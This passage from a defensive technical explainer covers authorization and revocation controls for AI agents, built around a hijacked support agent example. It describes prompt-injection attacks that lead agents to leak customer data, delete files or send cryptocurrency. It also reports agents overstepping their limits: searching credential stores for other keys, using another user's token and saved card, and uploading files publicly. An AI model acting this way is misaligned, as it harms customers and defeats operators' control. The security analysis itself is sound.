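The researchers built a monitor that combines receipts with records of changes. It reports a revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated, and a late receipt can't erase a violation it has recorded. They tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete, a rule that stopped at C4 made five such mistakes, and the monitor made none. The researchers chose the cases and the right answers themselves, so the test checks the monitor's logic more than its performance in unfamiliar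 conditions.

### What outlives a revoked token

Work that the agent started earlier can continue even if every gateway refuses the old token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has reserved a resource with a provider and queued a job. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. The queue has already accepted the job, so another program picks it up and uses the reservation.

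The support agent could leave similar things behind:

| What remains | Example | Why it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Derived token | A helper agent holds a narrower token that came from the support agent's | A resource server may check it without looking up the original |
| Queued job | 200 replies are waiting in the mail system | The mail system accepted them before the revocation |
| Scheduled task | A nightly job emails a list of open tickets to a supplier | The scheduler starts it without the agent |
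| Prepared operation | The ticket system has approved a bulk merge but not yet applied it | The final step may not check the token again |

Cancelling the agent's task doesn't guarantee that its work has stopped either. Zhu and Wang point out that the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as a request. A reply confirms only that the other system has accepted the request or tried to act on it, and work already under way may still finish.

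Deleting everything connected to the agent could do unnecessary damage. Suppose the finance department has also approved the nightly job. If either approval is enough, the job should continue under the finance department's authority, with a record of the change. If the job needs both, it has to stop when the head of support withdraws her approval.

### Accounting for all work under a grant

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol to establish that a withdrawn approval can no longer cause anything new. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, where the "root" is the original approval, such as the head of support's grant. Applied to the support agent, the protocol works as follows:

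1. The authorization server retires the current version of the grant, so nobody can issue or extend access under it. At the same moment it fixes a list of every system and channel that the agent's work could reach.
2. The operator's software finds the tokens, jobs, schedules and other items that depend on the old grant.
3. Each system that can carry out a protected operation installs a fence, a rule that refuses any further operation under the old grant. The systems can't all do this at once, so some may accept work after step 1 but before their own fence is in place. They must issue a receipt for each such operation.
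4. Each remaining item has to finish, expire, meet a fence, or move to another approval that is sufficient without the old grant.
5. The software matches every message sent between systems with exactly one outcome: the destination accepted it, refused it or let it expire. This catches a job that has left one queue and not yet reached the next, when both queues look empty.
6. Each system signs a report, and a separate program combines the reports into a verdict.

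The verdict is one of three:

- "Quiescent" means that the reports account for everything on the list and that no system will accept a new protected operation under the old grant.
- "Not quiescent" means that the evidence shows something still open, such as a queued job.
- "Indeterminate" means that the evidence is missing or contradictory, without proof that anything is still running.

If some evidence is missing but a known job is still open, the verdict is "not quiescent". A missing report never counts as a success, however long the wait. The protocol also doesn't undo anything. If the mail system sent 50 replies before its fence was in place, a "quiescent" verdict confirms only that receipts exist for them.

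Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases on a local program. In the most informative ones, a worker had already scheduled an operation when the controller tried to stop it. Cancellation alone did not stop the operation in either of the two cases tested, and neither did retiring the grant without a fence in the one case tested. Retiring the grant and installing a fence stopped the operation in both cases tested, and the fence still worked after a restart and against a process that held out-of-date information.

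Eleven of the 17 cases produced a verdict: six quiescent, three not quiescent and two indeterminate. The rest covered the cancellation failures and attempts to misuse the protocol, such as reopening a closed channel. All 17 gave the expected result. A separately written checker agreed with each one and rejected all 44 records the researchers had altered.

These results show that the program follows its own rules, but the tests involved no outside mail service, queue or agent platform. The researchers also designed the cases around the protocol, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle failures they didn't think of.

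The protocol's guarantee holds only if the list fixed in step 1 includes every system, channel and protected operation that work under the grant can reach. If a listed file store can't supply a report, the verdict is "indeterminate". But if the file store isn't listed, the software can't detect that a report is missing and may declare the grant quiescent while a job there continues. A forgotten test server or a key never placed under the identity system could cause the same error.

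Few operators could get a "quiescent" verdict for a real agent today, because every provider involved would have to support fences and report all unfinished work. Zhu and Wang's steps are still useful as a manual procedure, and "indeterminate" is the right entry for a provider that can't answer.

### Tokens that the issuer never sees

Listing derived tokens is hardest when the issuer didn't create them. With token exchange, the authorization server issues each narrower token and can keep a record of it. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, instead let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The support agent could take a token for all tickets, limit it to reading one ticket, and pass it to a helper agent. The helper could narrow it again for another agent. This is fast and works across organisations, but the authorization server may have no record of either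 new token.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". If a user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear, immediate way to pass that decision down the chain. Resource servers could refuse the whole chain if every narrowed token carried an identifier from the original token. But someone would still have to send the revoked identifier to each server, and the delivery problem that Liu and colleagues studied would arise at every one.

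The white paper recommends SSF for spreading revocations, along with OpenID Provider Commands, a newer protocol that lets a login system directly instruct an application to end a user's access. It also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, as Parakhin's call budgets do. If a token's holder can copy it, such a budget works only if the resource servers share one count for the whole chain. Otherwise, each copy might get its own allowance.

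Revocation can also leave the agent's identity in place. South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, the permanent removal of an agent's identity and all its entitlements. A company that revokes the support agent's tokens but keeps its registration and its entries on other systems' access lists leaves a dormant account that someone could reactivate. An operator that doesn't plan to bring the agent back should delete the identity, remove it from every access list, and reassign or shut down whatever it owned.

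Some products connect the two steps. MacGuire (2026) describes xChk, an identity service in which deleting an agent also revokes the agents registered beneath it and their keys. That helps if the support agent has registered helpers, but the service finds them through its own registry, so it wouldn't find an unregistered helper that had received a copied key.

### What a revocation button leaves out

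An agent can still have access after an administrator confirms a revocation, even if the tool works as documented. *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, from Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, describes a button that lets an administrator revoke the organisation's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens during a suspected incident. This includes the administrator's own connections, among them any made through the Model Context Protocol. The revocation runs in the background, so it may not have finished when the administrator confirms it.

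Buildkite lists what the button does not affect:

- personal API access tokens,
- agent tokens (in Buildkite, an "agent" is a program that runs builds),
- browser sessions,
- OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens,
- access to other organisations,
- new authorizations made after the administrator confirms the action.

An AI agent that connects to Buildkite with an employee's personal API token would therefore keep working. So would an agent whose OAuth access token came without a refresh token, although an administrator could easily assume that "revoke OAuth access" included it. Browser sessions also survive, so an intruder who controls an employee's session may be able to use it to authorise a new connection. The administrator has to end these kinds of access separately, and should close the browser sessions before allowing anyone to reconnect.

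Buildkite's published list is useful because an administrator can turn each exclusion into a task. If a provider publishes no such list, the operator can create one credential of each type in a test organisation, run the revocation tool there, and check which credentials still work.

### Checking the support agent's revocation

The operator should prepare the list of systems and the test calls before an incident, because the agent's own records may be unavailable or unreliable during one. After revoking access at 14:00, the operator can work through the following checks:

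1. **Test the old token at every resource server.** Make one harmless call to the ticket system, the mail system and the file store. Each should reply "invalid_token"; an "insufficient_scope" error would mean that the old token still works there. If the token is bound to a key, the test has to use that key, or the server will refuse the call for the wrong reason.

2. **Repeat the test where several gateways share an address.** Suppose eight gateways share the load at random. If four still accept the token, ten test calls will almost certainly reveal it. If only one does, ten calls will miss it 26% of the time, and the operator needs 35 to bring that below 1%. Testing each gateway directly is better where the network allows it.

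3. **Try to get a new token.** The authorization server should refuse the old refresh token. If the agent acts in its own right, it should also refuse the old client key.

4. **List the descendants.** Look for tokens issued by exchange, helper agents, queued messages, scheduled tasks, automatic notifications to other systems and half-finished operations. Cancel each one in the system that holds it, and check there that it has gone.

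5. **Wait out the longest lifetime.** A one-hour access token issued just before 14:00 expires at about 15:00. If a service that checks tokens locally could exchange it at the last minute for a 15-minute credential, and servers allow five minutes for clock differences, access could last until 15:20. Cached replies and longer chains of credentials can add to this. Keep any emergency blocks in place until the whole period has passed.

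6. **Compare the records of effects.** Get lists of changed tickets, sent mail and modified files from the systems themselves, starting at 14:00. Trace every entry under the agent's identity, or under the head of support's if the agent used her authority, to a person or to work that a system accepted before the cut. Check the access logs as well, because reading a customer's ticket changes nothing in it.

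7. **Write down what remains unknown.** If the mail system's vendor can't say whether its queue still holds the agent's messages, record that system as unconfirmed and keep watching its outgoing mail.

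## What a valid, narrow token still allows

The support agent now holds only tickets.read, tickets.write and mail.send. Suppose a ticket contains malicious instructions that the model follows. The agent opens another customer's ticket, copies the invoice and home address, and emails them to an outsider. The ticket and mail systems accept these calls because the token is valid and the calls stay within its tickets.read and mail.send scopes.

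*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) includes trials in which an agent's software held a valid token for deleting files in one area. When hostile content named a target inside that area, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials (74%), and the token permitted each deletion.

### Scopes leave the arguments open

A scope such as mail.send permits an operation but doesn't restrict its arguments, which here are the recipient and text of the message. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes scopes as approval for fixed kinds of action, while the resource server decides whether to grant access. For mail.send, that server is the mail system, which has no record of which customer opened which ticket, so it can't distinguish a proper reply from a leak.

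*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, extends OAuth with rich authorization requests, which let a client describe in detail the access it wants. In the main example, a client asks to make one payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's bank account. The user approves those details, and the authorization server passes them to the resource server, which helps enforce them. The support agent's software could similarly ask to send one email about ticket 4812 to the customer who opened it.

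This works only if the mail system supports such requests, because each provider defines its own types of detail and what their fields mean. An entry also covers every combination of the values in its fields. For example, a client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries, because a single entry listing "read" and "write" along with contacts and photos would also cover writing contacts and reading photos.

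Detailed permissions are also harder to narrow than scopes. An authorization server can easily check that three scopes are a subset of six, but Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two sets of details, so the server needs separate rules for each provider's interface. The standard also gives clients no common way to find out which details a server expects, or which were missing when a call fails. A draft by Zehavi (2026), *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes ways to do both.

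Someone or something still has to supply the correct recipient. A supervisor would soon stop reading each request at 50 tickets a day, so software would have to make the requests and take the address from the ticket system, not the model.

### Checking each call at a gateway

A gateway can check arguments without changes to the mail system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program run. An agent could use it for routine changes, but setting the number to zero would shut the program down. The design's gateway therefore sends the tool's name and arguments to a policy engine, along with the identities of the agent and user.

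Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none has a default check that refuses calls with unauthorised argument values. Developers can add one, and Stripe may make further checks on its own servers, which the audit didn't cover.

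Mellafe Zuvic also built a checkpoint called ScopeGate, which makes these checks in order:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as a bank account, must have approved values.
3. A payment must be a real number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. A call that could do harm if repeated must carry a key that identifies repeats.
5. ScopeGate refuses the call if any check fails or causes an error.

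In a test with a mock merchant, LangChain's default process sent a payout to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 bad calls in a prepared set and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted to its refusals. It accepted all 10 legitimate calls in the control test, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 26%. Testing also found that an earlier prototype accepted a malformed amount, so the checkpoint needs retesting whenever its code changes.

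The choice of model affects how often the gateway has to intervene. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark, 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in an average of 60% of trials, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within both groups. The trials ran in a sandbox on tasks by a single researcher, so they don't predict the rate for a deployed agent, but they suggest that operators should recheck the gateway before switching to a cheaper model.

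For the support agent, the gateway could allow mail only to the address stored for the customer who opened the current ticket. The gateway has to get the ticket number from the work queue, because a hijacked agent could name another ticket. Since tickets.write might let the agent change the stored address, the gateway also has to prevent that. Mellafe Zuvic sets the general condition that no approved value may come from a model's output, even indirectly.

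A fixed list of recipients doesn't suit every job. *ToolFence* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. If a message from elsewhere makes the agent substitute another account, the agent still uses the right tool, so a list of permitted tools won't stop the payment. ToolFence checks whether the recipient came from the bill the user specified. A forged bill would still supply the wrong account, so the operator also needs a way to verify the bill.

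Argument checks work best alongside identity checks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) compared a gateway that does both with two simpler designs. One checked only arguments and missed five cases in which an attacker posed as the agent's owner, because the requested action would have been fine coming from the owner. The other only tracked delegated authority and blocked none of the attacks in the comparison, since it had no rules about arguments. The combined gateway blocked all six attempts that models made in the seven case studies it was designed to handle. It doesn't stop owners from ordering destructive actions they are allowed to take.

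Limits on arguments also help when there is no attacker. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet. A stranger asked it for about $320, and it sent its entire holding of one crypto token, which its operator valued at about $450,000. Reports attributed this to an error. A spending cap would have stopped the payment whatever the agent intended.

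Some designs instead compare each call with what the user asked for. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) uses the user's request to derive a temporary policy that can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. This suits an assistant that takes instructions from its owner. It suits the support agent less well because a hostile customer can write the request, which is also the problem with a classifier that picks scopes from a ticket's text.

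Even with a perfect recipient check, the agent could reply to the right customer and include another customer's invoice. To prevent that, the operator has to control where information goes after the agent reads it.

### Permitted calls that combine badly

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, gets industry figures from the web, combines them and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to make each of these calls, but together they send confidential salaries outside the company. Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering.

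The simplest remedy is to forbid dangerous combinations of access. According to its *capability matrix* documentation, Bernstein, a program that launches and coordinates agents, blocks any agent whose tools together give it access to private data, untrusted input and a way to communicate externally. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which the support agent had two of the three when its tickets counted only as untrusted input. But tickets can also contain addresses, invoices and passwords. If the operator classes the tickets as private data too, the narrowed agent has all three, and Bernstein would block it.

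Splitting the agent's work in two could satisfy the rule. The agent would read tickets and write draft replies, and separate software without a language model would send each draft to the stored address. The agent could then no longer choose the recipient, but a draft could still leak another customer's data.

Rules can also cover the order of calls. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) assigns every ordered pair of tools one of three results: allow, deny or audit. Blocking the agent from sending mail after it has read a ticket would make it useless, because it reads a ticket before sending every reply. Auditing the pair would record the calls but wouldn't prevent the leak.

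Another option is to hide a dangerous tool until the agent needs it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, point out that an agent asked only to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. Their system makes a high-risk tool available only if the task requires it and a trusted source has confirmed the necessary facts, such as the recipient. In tests with seven hosted models, the system stopped injected text from triggering the tools it targeted, except when the text could forge the confirmation. Iyer and Suresh Babu also state that the system doesn't prevent bad tool arguments or misuse once a tool is legitimately available. The support agent needs to send mail on nearly every ticket, so hiding the tool would protect it only briefly.

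### Following the data

ChainCaps tracks the information itself. Each piece of data carries a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines several inputs, the result can go only where all of them could go:

budget of result = tool's limit ∩ budget of input 1 ∩ budget of input 2 ∩ …

Suppose the contents of Anna's ticket may go only into a reply to Anna or back into her ticket, and the same rule applies to Ben's. A summary that uses both tickets has an empty budget, because no destination is allowed for both. The agent can't email it to Anna, Ben or an outsider. Further processing can't restore a destination, because each step can only keep or shrink the set of allowed destinations.

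Software can't determine which parts of what a model has read influenced its output, so ChainCaps treats everything in the model's working context as an influence. If the agent reads Anna's ticket and then Ben's in one session, it can no longer reply to either. Starting a new session for each ticket avoids this. In the study, resetting the budget between tasks cut wrong refusals on difficult but harmless tasks from 45% to 20%. The operator also has to clear the model's context when resetting the budget, or the agent could carry Anna's data into a session where the software no longer tracks it.

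Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, running each three times. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached, or helped to authorise, a destination outside its budget. Without ChainCaps, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With ChainCaps, between 0% and 4.8% succeeded, and the models still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The researchers chose tasks that focus on this kind of failure, so the rates without protection don't describe ordinary business use.

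The results depended heavily on the manifests, the files in which someone declares what each tool may read and where it may send data:

| Who or what guided the manifest | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 100% | 100% |
| A checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages for blocked attacks fit a test with 11 attacks or a multiple of 11, so the sample was probably small, but the gap is still large enough to matter. An operator who installs the software without describing the tools properly could get many wrong refusals and little protection.

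ChainCaps also monitors only the data that passes through its checkpoint. Most of the attacks that still succeeded moved data through scripts or a command line, which the checkpoint couldn't fully monitor. The support agent has no command line, so this limit matters less for it than for a coding agent.

Restricting recipients and data flows doesn't limit the total amount an agent can read. The support agent may need to read any given ticket, but it never needs to read all of them. At 10 calls a second, it could read 36,000 tickets in an hour. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unresolved gaps in authorising agents. For an agent that handles 50 tickets a day, the operator could set a limit of 100 different tickets. A hijacked agent could still read 100 tickets in ten seconds, but it couldn't copy the whole archive.

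### Services that act with their own authority

A narrow token limits the calls an agent can make, but another service may respond to an allowed call by doing something more powerful. Suppose a company's billing system issues a refund whenever a ticket's status changes to "refund approved". The support agent has no billing scope, but it can use tickets.write to change the status, and the billing system then issues the refund under its own authority.

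This is another form of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. The support agent is one deputy when a hostile ticket steers it. In the refund example, the billing system becomes a second deputy when it acts on the agent's request.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* recounts a real case in which an attacker got the chatbot Grok to pass a hidden transfer instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. A check on the recipient and amount could have identified the payment as unauthorised, regardless of how the attacker had persuaded the bots.

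The remedy is for the powerful service to check the requester's authority rather than rely on its own. The billing system could require a record that a named employee approved the refund, and ignore any status that an agent can change. Surapani and colleagues argue that such a decision requires knowing both the chain of delegation, which shows who gave the agent its authority, and the source of the content that prompted the action. A valid chain from the head of support to the agent isn't enough if the instruction to pay came from a customer's message.

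If the billing system lets the head of support issue refunds of any amount, a hijacked agent acting for her can still request a false refund. The system then needs its own checks on the request's arguments, such as a maximum amount and a rule that refunds go only to the card that made the original payment.

### A gap analysis of multi-agent frameworks

When agents pass work to other agents, each one can become a confused deputy for the next. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether common frameworks limit the damage. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and they test whether the agent can still exceed the authority that someone gave it. They consider four threats:

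- an agent uses legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose,
- a thief reuses a stolen token elsewhere,
- injected text leads an agent to use permissions that its task doesn't require,
- a compromised helper agent holds more authority than its task needs.

They derive eight requirements from these. Authority must be traceable to a person's grant and must only narrow as agents pass it on. Credentials must be short-lived, tied to their holder and replaced automatically. Revocations must reach the systems that enforce them, and a tamper-evident log must cover every privileged action. Above all, infrastructure outside the model must decide whether to allow each action, because a hijacked model that controls its own access can grant itself whatever the attacker wants.

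LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and were vulnerable to all four threats. The Model Context Protocol partially protects against stolen tokens, because each token specifies the server it is for, but the study found it vulnerable to the other three threats. Its exact score is uncertain because two of the paper's tables conflict. One shows partial support for rotation and revocation but none for logging, and the other shows the reverse.

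Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph in their tests, with a fixed script in place of a model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for the protocol they read the specification. A script can show whether a framework blocks a call, but not how often real agents would make one. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. The result means developers have to supply the controls themselves, but it doesn't show how many have failed to. Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion about how LangGraph treats arguments.

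Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that meets their requirements. It blocked all four threats, withstood 11 direct attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could perform an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The 1.5 follows from the design, because it is the average size of the tasks that the scenarios assigned. More usefully, a helper's reach through the broker does not grow as the company adds systems, as it would with a broad token.

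Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They measured a delay of 2.6 microseconds per decision in a simplified program on a laptop. The broker from He and Yu, which dealt with real cloud services, added 28 to 137 milliseconds.

The broker guarantees that an agent can't exceed the authority it received, but an agent with authority to "send mail" can still message the wrong customer. The broker can prevent confused-deputy attacks that go beyond the assigned task, but it wouldn't stop the support agent's leak unless the task specified the recipient.

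### Other credentials within reach

Narrowing or revoking one token has little effect if the agent can find another. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes an example in which a user asked an agent to upload code and propose a change, but the user's GitHub token had been revoked. The agent searched the machine's credential stores and found keys for other services. Under the study's grading rules, this isn't identity misuse, because the agent didn't act under someone else's identity. In a hypothetical example from the study, an agent uses a colleague's token despite a note not to share it, which is severe under the same rules.

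An agent may use a credential without finding out whose it is. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested seven agents that had another user's valid token in their stored memory. When the memory didn't name the token's owner, each agent used the token in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. None used it in runs without the memory. One model checked whose account it had entered in only 5 of 116 runs.

In 29 runs, agents used another user's token and still passed the benchmark's official check, so measuring task success alone would have missed these cases. Labelling the token's owner doesn't fully prevent this. One agent ignored the label and bought earbuds with the other user's saved card, and the purchase passed all nine of the benchmark's tests.

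The operator should therefore search the agent's files, environment settings and stored memory for credentials before relying on a narrow token. Hard-coded keys appear to be common in chatbots, according to one vendor's figures. The operator needs to replace these keys as well as delete them, because copies may exist elsewhere. The new keys can go into a secret broker, which attaches the credential to each approved call, as MiniScope's checkpoint does, so the agent has no key to leak or reuse.

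A hijacked agent can still make harmful requests through a secret broker, because the broker can't check the purpose of an approved type of call. The broker also doesn't cover credentials that arrive as data. If a customer pastes a password into a ticket, tickets.read delivers it to the model. Software can remove text that looks like a key before the model reads the ticket, but it will miss some credentials, particularly ordinary passwords.

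### Actions that need no token

Some actions never involve the authorization server, so changing an agent's scopes can't prevent them. For example, an agent with an open internet connection can send data to a public website without logging in. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a training exercise at OpenAI in which an agent was instructed to work with local files but uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service because its collaborators couldn't open the local copy. The service created a link that let anyone download the workbook.

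Tools may also accept calls from anyone. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Revoking the support agent's token would not affect its access to such a server.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for cyber tests in July 2026. Some of them used it for unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

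Network and process isolation can close these routes. The operator can run the support agent in its own container or virtual machine that holds no other programs' files, and allow it to connect only to the gateway. All other connections then fail, whether or not they need a token. On the agent's behalf, the gateway can connect to the ticket and mail systems, and to the model provider's service if the model runs elsewhere.

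Isolation is hard to maintain for an agent that researches questions on the web, because the agent needs to reach many destinations. If someone extends the list of allowed destinations after every complaint, it will eventually allow almost anything. A network rule also controls where a connection goes, but usually not what it carries. The support agent has to reach the mail system, so the leaked invoice would travel over a permitted connection. Isolation therefore has to be combined with the recipient check.

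### What identity controls guarantee, and on what conditions

Scopes and revocation are still useful despite these limits. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the same kind of hostile content caused 31 deletions inside the token's scope and none outside it. The system refused all 83 attempts to delete something outside the scope, and all 123 attempts by agents that had no token. The 83 attempts came from only 16 hostile texts and three models, so they are weaker evidence than 83 independent attacks would be. They still illustrate the main advantage of an identity-layer control, which is that it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack or behaving well.

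Narrowing the tokens also limits the loss. Before the change, the hostile ticket could have exposed the head of support's mailbox and every customer contract. Now the agent's tokens reach only tickets and outgoing mail. The remaining exposure is serious, but the operator can list in advance what is at risk and place the argument and data-flow checks there.

Separate credentials also make actions attributable. If the token names both the agent and the head of support, an investigator can tell the agent's messages from hers. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each consequential action to the person who delegated the authority for it, confirm that it stayed within that authority, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

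These benefits depend on how the operator has set up the system:

| Condition | What it requires for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Every route to the data passes a check | The ticket and mail systems refuse calls that bypass the gateway |
| The model can't change the rules or the facts they use | The agent can't edit its scopes, the recipient list or customers' stored addresses |
| The agent has its own identity | It doesn't share a registration or password with staff or other agents |
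| An attacker can't take over that identity | The key that proves it stays outside the model's reach, preferably in hardware |
| Changes reach the systems that enforce them | Old tokens expire quickly, and the operator tests each gateway after a revocation |
| No other authority is available | The agent's machine, memory and network offer no spare keys or open tools |

If one condition fails, the damage may go well beyond one scope. Dantuluri and Sundi found that even their key-bound tokens worked for an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity. An administrator's key forgotten on the support agent's server could allow more access than the operator removed.

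Tracing an action to its cause also requires more than knowing which token was used. The mail system's log records that the support agent sent the invoice, but not that a hostile ticket caused it to. For investigators to establish that link, the gateway must also record which tickets the agent had read before it sent the message.
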